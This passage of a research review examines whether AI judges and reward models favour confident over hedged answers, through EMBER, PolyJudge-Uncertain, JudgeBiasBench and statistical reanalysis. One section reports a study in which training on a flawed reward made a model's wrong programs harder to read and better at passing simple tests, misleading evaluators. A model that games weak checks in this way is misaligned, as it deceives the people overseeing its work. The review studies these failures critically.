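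But PPO-M relies on the preference labels to determine which answers deserve confidence. If annotators chose a false answer because it sounded confident, the correction would train the reward model to favor stating that answer even more confidently.

### Two looser comparisons

Hosking and colleagues found that, at a given level of perceived quality, people rated Llama 2 13B Chat's answers as more assertive than Command 52B's. They suggest that RLHF may have raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality.

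Comparing Llama 2 with Command is a poor test of that idea. Meta had trained Llama 2 by reinforcement learning against a reward model, and Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores, so both had learned from human preferences. The models also differed in size, base model and training data. Llama 2 followed instructions about style better, which would make its tone vary more in an experiment that asked for different tones. Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and recommend repeating the comparison with equivalent base models.

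Wen and colleagues asked whether training on imperfect rewards makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In their question-answering experiment, readers accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, but the experiment suffers from the missing passages that Chandna and colleagues found. In their programming experiment, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available. This imitated their human evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program.

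After the model was trained, evaluators with programming experience accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The programs had become harder to read and better at passing simple tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often, so the flaw lay in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

These results support the general claim that training exploits whatever evaluators fail to check. However, they provide little evidence about assertiveness, because the programming reward did not depend on wording.

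### From writing to grading

A model that writes confidently does not necessarily give higher grades to confidently worded answers, because writing depends on which words the model tends to produce, while grading depends on how it responds to an instruction to find the better answer. The inference from how a model writes to how it grades is the least tested part of the argument.

One of the models in the confidence-score experiment seems to bridge the gap. Tulu-2-DPO-7B is a language model trained by DPO, and its own probabilities can serve as a reward score:

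score = β × log(probability of the answer after training / probability before training),

where β is a constant. By this measure, Leng and colleagues found that it favoured high confidence just as ordinary reward models did. But the score reflects how much training raised the chance of writing an answer. A higher score for "Confidence: 9" means that training made the model readier to write that line. The model might still ignore the line if a developer prompted it to grade the answer.

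Bharadwaj and colleagues tested prompted judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on their five features. The judges chose the more flattering of two answers about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Preference training is a plausible cause, but the study didn't test versions of these judges from before that training, so it can't show where their bias toward flattery came from.

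### Other places the bias could come from

A reward model could learn to favour confident wording from raters who have no bias at all. In the outputs that Zhou and colleagues collected, 53% of answers with strengtheners were correct, against 32% of those with weakeners. Suppose annotators compare one answer of each kind, drawn independently, and always choose the correct one. Among pairs with exactly one correct answer, they would choose the confident answer

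(0.53 × 0.68) / (0.53 × 0.68 + 0.47 × 0.32) ≈ 71%

of the time. A reward model that couldn't check the facts would fit these flawless labels by giving confident wording a lead of about 0.9 points. It would then carry that lead over to cases where the confident answer is wrong. The bias would come from the preference data, but people would not have it.

The bias could also come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. Reference works state facts plainly, and people who are guessing tend to hedge, so a model could link hedging with error before it sees any preference label. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) counted epistemic markers in pretraining data and found that their frequency varies between domains. It concludes that how models express uncertainty probably depends on training data and context, as well as on how uncertain they are. The base models'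 tendency to use weakeners doesn't rule out pretraining as a source, since a model can write many hedges and still treat them as a sign of a poor answer.

Instruction tuning comes between pretraining and RLHF and usually consists of imitating good answers. If those answers rarely hedge, the model could learn that good answers don't hedge. The GPT-3 comparison is evidence against instruction tuning as the source of confident writing, because the instruction-tuned version still used more weakeners than strengtheners. The comparison didn't test how the models grade answers.

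A judge may also rely on tone because it can't identify the correct answer. If so, the bias should shrink as judges become more knowledgeable. The results from Fein and colleagues suggest that lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the bias. Hedging correct answers lowered a reward model's accuracy, but in some cases the model had ranked the same answer first when it was stated plainly, so it had at least some information about which answer was right.

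The researchers then found and removed a direction in the models' internal activity that separates hedged answers from direct ones. After this correction, the models favoured direct wording on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged wording on questions they had ranked wrongly. The models evidently already contained information about their own reliability, which the penalty for hedging had obscured. Still, a judge with only a faint idea of the right answer would be the easiest to sway, so ignorance and a learned penalty probably both contribute to the bias.

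### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would train copies of one base model on different preference labels. One copy would learn from ordinary crowd labels. Another would learn from labels for the same pairs by people who had checked every claim. A third would learn from checked labels on pairs chosen so that hedged and confident answers were right equally often. The researchers would then have each copy grade identical answers in hedged, plain and emphatic versions, and test the base and instruction-tuned models in the same way. The explanations predict different results:

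| Source of the bias | Where it should appear |
|---|---|
| Raters' own bias | After training on crowd labels, but not on checked ones |
| Confident answers being right more often | After training on either set of labels for the original pairs, but not on the balanced pairs |
| Pretraining | Already in the base model |
| Instruction tuning | After instruction tuning, before any preference training |
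| Lack of knowledge | In every copy, mainly on questions the judge can't answer |

Several studies have carried out parts of this design. Leng and colleagues reversed a reward model's preference for high confidence on rejected answers by changing the training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained models with added pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses, which cut the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. These results show that preference data can change a bias, but not that it caused the bias, because retraining could weaken a bias from any source.

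Studies that train different base models on the same data test more directly where a bias comes from, but they concern other biases and disagree about the source. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) examined how the opening words of a text sway a reward model. The base models had different patterns of preferences, which became similar after training on the same data. This suggests that the preference data is the main source of the bias.

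*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found a more persistent bias. Reward models built on Llama favoured words about agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion, or connection with others. More preference data reduced the difference, but in one set of models a striking gap remained after training on more than 630,000 preferences. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model, whichever preference data they are trained on.

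*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) applies a similar method to cognitive biases, the systematic reasoning errors that psychologists study in people. It swaps instruction data between models to see whether a bias follows the data or stays with the pretrained model, and concludes that these biases originate in pretraining and are modified by later tuning. If assertiveness bias arises the same way, a judge could share it with human raters without having learned it from their ratings, because people also wrote most of the judge's pretraining text.

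## The case that judges have the bias and careful people do not

The explanations so far assume that people and model judges lean the same way. Lee, Hwang and colleagues concluded otherwise in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, a 2024 paper presented at the NAACL language-technology conference in 2025. They built the EMBER test set and found that five model judges changed their verdicts when answers contained epistemic markers. They then gave some of the same answers to people, whose accuracy hardly changed, and concluded that model judges fail to mimic people in this respect.

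### How EMBER works

The question-answering part of EMBER has 2,000 items, half from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and half from the quiz set TriviaQA. Each item pairs a question and its reference answers with a reply from GPT-4 or Microsoft's New Bing. In an earlier dataset, people had judged 1,691 of these replies correct and 309 incorrect.

The team took the 20 most common strengtheners and the 20 most common weakeners from Zhou and colleagues' 2024 catalogue. For each reply, they randomly drew one strengthener and one weakener, weighted by how often models use them, and had GPT-4o work each into the text without changing the meaning. The co-authors checked the results and edited about 2% of them. The judge receives the question, the reference and a plain, strengthened or hedged version of the reply, and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the reply is correct.

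The instruction-following part has 823 items, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o wrote both by rewording a reference answer and adding a plausible mistake to one. Each answer comes in three versions, which makes nine possible pairs. The judge has to pick the correct answer without seeing the reference. Because judges often favour an answer because of its position, the team ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

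Accuracy can stay level while many individual verdicts change, so Lee and colleagues also report a Verdict Switch Rate:

verdict switch rate = (right to wrong) + (wrong to right)

change in accuracy = (wrong to right) − (right to wrong).

For example, when both answers in a pair contained a hedge, Llama-3-8B changed 10.1% of its verdicts from right to wrong and 12.0% from wrong to right. Its switch rate was 22.1%, but its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. The hedges made its verdicts erratic without pushing them in either direction. When GPT-4o graded hedged versions of GPT-4's correct replies, 19.4% of its verdicts changed from right to wrong and 0.4% from wrong to right. Its switch rate of 19.8% and accuracy loss of 19.0 points were almost the same, as expected from a one-way bias.

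### Grading one answer at a time

All five judges are 2024 versions of their models, well behind current ones. They accepted these shares of GPT-4's correct replies:

| Judge | Plain | Strengthened | Hedged | Change from plain to hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | −47.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | −3.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | −5.2 |
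| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | −3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | −19.0 |

The GPT-4-turbo row differs from the paper's main table, which has evidently swapped this judge's results for correct and incorrect replies. The main table shows the judge accepting 2.0 points more of the correct replies when they were hedged, so the paper describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favours markers. But the appendix gives the same results separately for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and those figures combine to a drop of 3.2 points. With the swap corrected, all five judges accepted plain correct replies most often, strengthened ones next and hedged ones least.

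The headline drops come from GPT-4's replies. The drops were smaller for New Bing's replies, at 25.8 points for Llama-3-8B and 6.6 for GPT-4o. Averaged over all the correct replies, the drop was about 36 points for Llama-3-8B and 13 for GPT-4o. The paper doesn't explain why the drop depends so much on which system wrote the reply.

On the TriviaQA questions, GPT-4o accepted 98.4% of GPT-4's correct replies when they were plain and 76.7% when they were hedged. Trouble recognising a correct reply can't explain the drop, because GPT-4o could match nearly all of the plain versions to the reference.

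Strengtheners had a smaller effect, and on wrong replies it was contrary to what Hosking and colleagues had found in people. Llama-3-8B rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong replies without a strengthener and 61.6% with one. Three of the other judges also rejected more of these replies when strengthened, and GPT-4-turbo's rate didn't change. On New Bing's wrong replies, no judge's rejection rate fell by more than 1.3 points. EMBER is good evidence that these judges penalised doubt, but almost no evidence that emphatic wording led them to accept mistakes.

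### Hedges that undercut the answer

EMBER treats every marker as irrelevant to correctness, which is doubtful for some of its weakeners. "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer" are close to refusals, and they account for 15% of the weakeners. "Seems unlikely" (7%) can reverse the claim it accompanies, and "not be entirely accurate" (3%) implies that the claim is partly wrong. A judge that rejected every reply containing one of these four phrases, and ignored all the other markers, would lose about a quarter of the correct replies, which is more than GPT-4o lost. The paper doesn't report results for each marker, so it's unclear how much of the penalty came from these phrases.

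The guidelines in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) tell human annotators to mark a response incorrect if the model claims not to know the answer. This rule is hard to apply to one of EMBER's hedged replies, which first declines to give a definitive answer but then names a television character and the actor who plays him. A grader could reasonably judge the reply by either part. EMBER labels it "incorrect" even though it contains the reference answer, "Rick", so the ground-truth labels are also somewhat noisy.

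Clumsy phrasing can also produce a penalty by itself. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) found a large penalty in a pilot study, but it disappeared after they fixed their templates.

### Choosing between two answers

The instruction-following part avoids some of this trouble, because the judge has to pick one of the answers and can't dismiss both as refusals. These are the shares of pairs in which each judge picked the correct answer:

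| Judge | Both plain | Correct hedged, wrong plain | Correct hedged, wrong strengthened | Correct plain, wrong strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 52.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 75.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 63.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 88.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.3% | 95.1% |

Hedging the correct answer lowered every judge's accuracy, and Llama-3-8B fell below the 50% expected from guessing. But all five judges were more accurate when the wrong answer had a strengthener and the correct one was plain than when both were plain. When the correct answer was hedged, the judges also chose the wrong answer less often if it had a strengthener than if it was plain.

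GPT-4o lost 5.0 points when comparing two answers, but 19.0 on GPT-4's correct replies in the question-answering part, where it was given the reference. One possible reason is that a judge who must say "Yes" or "No" can treat a hedge as a failure to answer, whereas a judge comparing two answers only has to decide which is better. The two tasks also use different questions, so these results can't show whether that explains the gap.

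Lee and colleagues then tested whether the penalty could change the ranking of two models. Llama-3-70B compared answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, and this time a pair could contain two right answers or two wrong ones. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons when neither model's answers contained markers. Its win rate fell to 22.8% when they added weakeners only to GPT-4o's answers.

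That loss of 35.8 points is more than twice the same judge's 16.5-point loss from hedging when exactly one answer was correct. Wording probably has more influence when both answers are right or both are wrong, because correctness can't decide between them. A developer relying on this judge would have ranked the better model second, even though choosing the less hedged of two right answers doesn't mean the judge missed an error.

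The test is an extreme case, since GPT-4o's hedges were unrelated to its confidence and the weaker model's answers had no hedges. The test also had no human judges. People might have shifted in the same direction, since Zhou and colleagues' annotators also chose hedged texts less often than plain ones, though by a much smaller margin.

### The comparison with people

The human study used only the question-answering part. Lee and colleagues recruited nine people with good English through a university's online community. Three graded 100 plain replies, three graded 100 strengthened ones, and three graded 100 hedged ones. The researchers showed the raters the reference answer and asked them to decide whether the reply matched it, without looking anything up. The raters earned $20 for an estimated 60 to 90 minutes of work. The researchers advised them to spend 40 seconds to a minute on each question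 and warned that rushing could reduce their pay.

The human annotators' accuracy was 87.3% on both plain and strengthened replies and 87.0% on hedged ones. The paper concludes that people judge by correctness and are unaffected by strengthening or hedging, which undermines the case for using model judges as a cheap substitute for them.

The human figures combine correct and incorrect replies, so they aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 19-point drop, which concerns correct replies only. Weighting the judges' published results by the number of replies of each kind gives figures on the same basis:

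| Grader | Plain | Strengthened | Hedged | Change from plain to hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.0% | 85.8% | 61.8% | −26.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 91.0% | 90.8% | 89.9% | −1.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 81.3% | 78.6% | 78.8% | −2.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 90.6% | 90.1% | 88.8% | −1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 89.6% | 89.2% | 79.7% | −9.9 |
| People | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.0% | −0.3 |

Three of the five judges lost between one and three points on this measure. Whether we can conclude that they differ from people depends on how precisely the study measured people.

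Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual formulas. The standard error of a proportion p from n independent judgments is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Each human group made 300 judgments, so

standard error of one group ≈ √(0.873 × 0.127 / 300) ≈ 1.9 points

standard error of the difference ≈ √(1.9² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.7 points.

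The 95% margin is 1.96 times the second figure, or about 5 points, so the result for hedging is −0.3 ± 5. That is compatible with people losing five points or gaining almost as many. A real drop would have to be about eight points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

But the judgments weren't independent, because three people graded each reply and usually agreed. As Miller explains, repeated judgments of one item carry less information than judgments of separate items. A rough correction based on the reported agreement between raters widens the margin to about 8 points. If the three groups graded versions of the same 100 replies, as the paper's description implies, comparing them reply by reply would narrow the margin again, but the paper gives only averages. Differences between raters add further uncertainty, since one person in a group of three who scored ten points below the others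 would lower the group's average by more than three points.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most common design for human evaluations at a leading language-technology conference in 2019 used three raters and 100 items. In simulations with typical variation between raters, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale. The simulations used graded quality ratings, so the threshold doesn't apply directly to right-or-wrong verdicts.

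EMBER's human study is thus precise enough to show that people differed from Llama-3-8B, and probably from GPT-4o. It can't show that they differed from the other three judges or that hedging has no effect on people. To support a claim of no effect, Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends an equivalence test, in which the researcher decides how small an effect would be negligible and checks whether the data rule out anything larger. On the simple calculation above, these data can't rule out a three-point drop for people, which is larger than the drop for three of the judges.

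Combining correct and incorrect replies also hides the kind of mistake that Hosking and colleagues studied. A random sample of 100 replies would contain about 15 wrong ones. If strengtheners had made raters miss an extra 20% of the wrong replies, overall accuracy would have fallen by only three points. If raters had penalized hedging by rejecting 2% more of the correct replies and 11% more of the wrong ones, their overall accuracy would have stayed about the same.

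The grouping may also have protected the human raters from the bias. Each rater saw 100 replies with the same kind of wording, so those in the hedged group saw a hedge every time and could quickly learn to ignore it. A model judge sees each reply separately and can't get used to the hedges. Raters also agreed least on hedged replies, with an average kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.79 on plain ones. Hedging may have made some raters stricter and others more lenient without changing the average, though with three raters in each group, the difference in agreement could easily be due to chance.

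### What the reference answer does for people

Even if the human result is right, it doesn't contradict the finding that paid raters miss errors in assertive text. Hosking and colleagues' raters read longer texts and judged factual accuracy "in absolute terms", with no reference answer. They had to suspect a claim before they would check it, and a confident tone could make them less suspicious. EMBER's raters only had to compare a short reply with the reference answer.

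Other guidelines for this kind of grading show how much the answer key simplifies the task. Under those in *Judging the Judges* (2024), people mark answers as a teacher marks an exam and accept any answer that means the same as one of the references. "December" is wrong if the reference is "December 20", however confidently the answer states it. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of its authors graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant documents. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88), and the paper credits these materials with making reliable grading possible without legal expertise. It didn't vary the tone of the answers, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

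Bayes' rule shows why a key should weaken the influence of tone. A grader's odds that a reply is correct are

final odds = odds from own knowledge × weight of the tone × weight of the key.

Suppose a rater without an answer key puts the odds that a reply is right at 1 to 1, and a confident tone doubles those odds. The rater's estimate rises from 50% to 67%, which may be enough to accept the reply. If the rater has a key and the reply contradicts it, suppose the rater cuts the original odds by a factor of 50. The same confident tone then raises the estimate from about 2% to about 4%, and the rater rejects the reply either way.

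The key protects a grader only on the facts it covers. The guidelines in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* tell annotators to accept a response that contains the reference answer without verifying its other claims, unless they are nonsensical. A confident falsehood elsewhere in the response would pass unchecked. Lee and colleagues had no raters working without the key, so their study can't separate the key's effect from that of the short replies or the advice to take time.

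EMBER's model judges had the same key, yet Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o still rejected many correct replies. Model judges can be stricter than people even when nobody has altered the wording. In *Beyond Case Law*, the model judge rejected 15% of the answers that people had accepted. These were 10.8% of all answers, while those that it accepted and people had rejected were only 0.9%. Some of the answers it rejected were factually consistent with the reference but too vague. A judge that requires a full and definite match would be more likely to reject a hedged answer. That would be a different failing from the one Hosking and colleagues found in people, who accepted wrong answers that sounded sure.

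## The case that the effect is small in capable judges

Several of EMBER's judges rejected correct answers that contained a hedge, even though the prompt included the reference answer. Datta and Baitalik tried to extend that finding to other languages but ended up questioning it. In their benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, the penalty for hedging when judges graded one answer at a time disappeared after they rewrote some clumsy sentences. The judges still strongly preferred the unhedged answer when comparing two equally correct ones.

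### Repairing the templates

PolyJudge-Uncertain starts from 320 short factual questions, each with a reference answer and a wrong alternative. Datta and Baitalik inserted both answers into fixed sentence templates. One template states the answer directly, and the other adds a phrase such as "I think" or "probably". They did this in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English:

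320 questions × 4 language varieties × 2 styles × 2 answers = 5,120 items.

The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It received the question, the reference and one answer, and decided whether the answer was correct.

In a pilot with five questions and 80 items, GPT-4o-mini accepted 19 of 20 correct direct answers (95%) and 12 of 20 correct hedged ones (60%). Datta and Baitalik then read the errors and found Hindi sentences that were unnatural or ambiguous enough for the judge to misread. They simplified the templates, added automatic checks for faults such as text in the wrong script, and built the full set. On the full set, GPT-4o-mini accepted 99.84% of the correct direct answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones, a difference of one answer in 1,280.

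The judge made only ten errors, and most were arguably mistakes in the benchmark. In seven, it accepted "Luna" as a name for the Moon, which the benchmark counted as wrong. Two more involved a doubtful Hindi answer about Thailand's currency.

The repair may not explain all of the change in the gap, because the full set also has 315 more questions than the pilot. Running the original five questions through the old and new templates would have isolated the effect of the wording. But the pilot's gap came from seven answers, so it was already weak evidence of a penalty.

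The contrast with EMBER is probably due partly to EMBER's near-refusals, since an answer hedged with "I think" still makes a claim. The task was also very easy. The judge only had to match a short answer to a reference and was correct 99.8% of the time, so there were almost no doubtful cases in which tone could make a difference.

### When two answers are equally right

Datta and Baitalik also gave GPT-4o-mini the answers in pairs, in random order and again with the reference. It had to choose the more correct answer or declare a tie:

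| Pair | Direct answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer correct, direct answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

They conclude that the judge uses assertiveness as a tie-breaker. It decides on correctness when it can, so a direct wrong answer beat a hedged right one only twice in 1,280 comparisons. When both answers are right, it picks the direct one almost every time.

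Datta and Baitalik call the direct answers "assertive", but these answers are plain statements with no strengtheners. The result therefore shows that the judge ranks hedged answers below plain ones, but not whether it would rank answers with strengtheners higher still.

The pairs of wrong answers fit the tie-breaker reading less well, because the judge declared a tie in 89% of them when it could have used tone to choose. The reference answer may explain the difference. If the reference is "Dodoma", then "It's Dodoma" matches it more closely than "I think it's Dodoma" does, and a judge looking for the more correct answer may choose the closer match. When both answers are wrong, directness doesn't bring either one closer to the reference. Datta and Baitalik accept that direct answers may simply suit the format of short factual questions, and they don't claim a general bias against hedging.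 Their study used only one judge and one grading prompt, and had no human raters for comparison.

Even a pure tie-breaker can distort a ranking. Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly and always hedges, while model B answers 80% correctly and never hedges. If their errors are independent, then

both are right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of questions

only A is right on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%

only B is right on 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%.

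A judge that always broke ties between correct answers in favour of the direct one would give B, the worse model, about 80% of the wins and A 18%, without ever preferring a wrong answer to a right one. This could partly explain why GPT-4o fell behind a weaker model in EMBER's ranking experiment when only GPT-4o's answers contained hedges.

The tie-breaker is weaker in longer texts. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small open models to choose between two summaries with the same content, then made one of the summaries more assertive. The assertive summary's share of the choices rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with a simple prompt, and by 8 to 14 points with a prompt that listed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria. The paper gives no margins of error, so the difference between the prompts is uncertain. Both shifts are much smaller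 than the near-unanimous preference in PolyJudge-Uncertain. The study compared assertive wording with ordinary wording, not hedged wording, and a long summary gives a judge many other features to choose by.

Experiments with other irrelevant cues suggest that close calls are generally the easiest to sway. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The researchers then added cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer. Across most of their tests, the cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that had a probability below 0.6 before the cue was added, and 3% of those above 0.9. But rewriting an answer in an emotional tone, or adding a fake citation to the better answer, reversed even confident verdicts. The researchers did not test assertiveness,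 so it's unclear which pattern it would follow.

### Longer answers without a reference

JudgeBiasBench is a harder test than PolyJudge-Uncertain because it uses full chatbot answers to a wide range of requests and gives the judge no reference answer. To make its 351 assertiveness pairs, Zhou and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite the better answer to sound less sure and the worse one to sound surer, and told it to change as little else as possible. They left out pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one.

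Each judge compares the answers before and after the rewriting. The Bias Sensitivity Rate is

BSR = (verdicts that were right before and wrong after) / (verdicts that were right before).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was right about 306 of the original pairs. The rewriting made it judge 18 of those pairs wrongly, so its rate is 18 / 306 = 5.9%. The rate excludes pairs that a judge got wrong before the rewriting, which is meant to separate bias from ignorance.

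These are the results for assertiveness for 14 of the 18 judges:

| Judge | Kind | Accuracy before rewriting | Bias Sensitivity Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General-purpose | 87.2% | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | General-purpose | 85.2% | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | General-purpose | 88.6% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose | 88.3% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | General-purpose | 75.5% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General-purpose | 70.1% | 23.3% |
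| GPT-3.5-Turbo | General-purpose | 67.5% | 35.3% |
| JudgeLM-7B | Fine-tuned to judge | 53.0% | 26.3% |
| Selene Mini 8B | Fine-tuned to judge | 80.1% | 43.8% |
| Auto-J-13B | Fine-tuned to judge | 67.0% | 45.5% |
| Prometheus 7B v2 | Fine-tuned to judge | 64.1% | 68.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | Reward model | 86.0% | 6.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen 8B) | Reward model | 85.2% | 7.0% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (Llama 8B) | Reward model | 81.8% | 21.6% |

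### What separates the judges

Among the general-purpose models, the four most accurate judges changed the fewest verdicts, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the least accurate, changed the most. The differences among the top models are too small to rank them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 18 verdicts, which gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 9%. Its lead over Kimi K2 could therefore be due to chance, but its lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo is too large for that.

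Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the strong models' performance to reasoning, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 can all work through a problem before answering. But Kimi K2, which used no extended reasoning, did slightly better than two of them on assertiveness. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability.

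The judges fine-tuned for grading did worst. Guessing on every rewritten pair would give a rate of 50%, so Prometheus, at 68.4%, did worse than chance on these pairs. Low accuracy doesn't fully explain this group's results, because Selene was more accurate than Qwen3-8B on the original pairs but lost a share of its correct verdicts more than twice as large.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may teach judges to rely on superficial features. The fairest check is to compare a fine-tuned judge with the model it came from. Selene, which was fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had an overall rate of 23.9% across the benchmark's twelve biases, compared with 31.6% for the original model. So fine-tuning seems to have made this judge less biased overall. The paper doesn't give the original model's rate for assertiveness, so that particular bias could have increased.

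Training matters for reward models. The two Skywork models in the table that are based on Llama 3.1 both have 8 billion parameters, but the newer one lost 6.3% of its correct verdicts and the older one 21.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to more preference data and better filtering. A small model with the right training can therefore match Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this measure. The researchers also trained reward models of different sizes to resist bias, and the overall rate stayed low at every size. When they gave similar training to judges that write out a verdict, the larger ones were less biased.

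### Why the same reward models look worse elsewhere

The same two Skywork-Reward-V2 models were among the five in which Fein and colleagues found a clear penalty for hedging. Both results can be true, because whether a bias changes a verdict depends on how far apart the answers were to begin with. Let *m* be the better answer's lead before the rewriting, and *b* the number of points by which the rewriting cuts that lead. The verdict changes only if

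b > m.

Fein and colleagues used short answers that differed in one fact, so the better answer may often have scored only slightly higher. The answers in JudgeBiasBench differ in many ways, and several of those differences may raise the better answer's score. The same penalty for hedging could then change few verdicts in JudgeBiasBench but many in Fein and colleagues' test.

The scores suggest that the newer Skywork model also reacts less to the rewriting. Averaged over the biases that apply to reward models, the better answer's lead fell by 7% with the newer model (from 9.15 points to 8.54) and by 30% with the older one (from 8.23 to 5.76). These averages are not specific to assertiveness.

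### How much of a low rate is bias

A rate of 6% sounds like a small bias, but several features of JudgeBiasBench could make the true figure lower or higher.

Some verdicts would have changed anyway. Over all twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. The benchmark's cues are supposed to favour the worse answer, so the intended bias can't explain the 291. If the verdicts were merely unstable, about as many would change in each direction. Subtracting one number from the other gives a rough estimate of the change beyond noise:

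(384 − 291) / 3,777 ≈ 2.5%,

compared with an overall Bias Sensitivity Rate of 10.2%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same calculation gives (1,087 − 118) / 3,112 ≈ 31%, compared with 35.2%. Noise could therefore account for most of the strong judge's rate but very little of the weak one's. For the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the numbers of changes in the two directions (288 and 243) did not differ significantly. The paper doesn't report wrong-to-right changes for assertiveness alone. The subtraction could also hide real effects, because a judge that dislikes a cue will sometimes change a wrong verdict to a right one.

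Lukassen and colleagues measure the noise directly by sending the judge the original prompt twice:

excess = (share of verdicts that change with the cue) − (share that change on repetition).

On pairs of answers from preference datasets, five general-purpose judges from 2026 changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 5.9% for assertiveness falls within that range, although that figure comes from a different model and different pairs. Reward models normally give the same text the same score, so repetition wouldn't be a useful control for them. A neutral rewording of both answers would instead show how many of their verdicts change for reasons unrelated to confidence.

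Some of the changed verdicts may be right. Two doctoral students checked 16 of the final assertiveness pairs and judged that the better answer was still better in 15. A perfect judge would change its verdict on a pair where the better answer was no longer better, and one pair in 16 is about 6%, as high as the rates at which the best judges change their verdicts. The sample is too small to give a reliable error rate for the benchmark, but occasional failures in the rewriting would be enough to produce a rate of this size.

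Other features could make the bias look too small. The rewriting hedges the better answer and adds strengtheners to the worse one, but EMBER's judges tended to mark down emphatic answers as well as hedged ones. In a judge like that, the two changes would partly offset each other.

Lukassen and colleagues found that the effect of a fake citation depended heavily on which answer contained it. For a typical decision model, a fake citation on the worse answer raised accuracy from 66% to 81%, and one on the better answer lowered it to 41%. The models tended to favor the answer without the fake citation, so a test that put citations only on the worse answer would have overstated the models' accuracy. To separate the effects of hedging and emphasis in JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues would need some pairs in which only the better answer is hedged and others in which only the worse answer is emphatic.

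The filtering by Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have removed the pairs that would best show the bias. The model discarded 149 of the original 500 pairs (30%) because it disagreed with the human preference after the rewriting. Many of those disagreements were probably unrelated to tone. On the benchmark's unfiltered pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the human labels 20 to 26% of the time before anyone added a cue. If Gemini is similar, disagreement on roughly 5 to 10% of the pairs remains unexplained. The rewriting may have improved the worse answer in some of these pairs. In others, the confident tone may have misled Gemini, which is the effect the benchmark is meant to detect.

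Even a few such pairs would matter. Suppose that the tone misled Gemini on 25 of the discarded pairs, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have judged all 25 correctly before the rewriting and wrongly after it. Claude's rate would then be

(18 + 25) / (306 + 25) ≈ 13%,

more than double the published figure. Different judges may well fail on the same pairs. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the prompts that changed the verdicts of general-purpose judges were largely the ones that changed the verdicts of decision models.

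### Judges released in 2026

Most of this evidence comes from old models. Zhou and colleagues published their results in 2026, but their judges date from 2025 or earlier. The five judges that Tapwal and colleagues used are even older.

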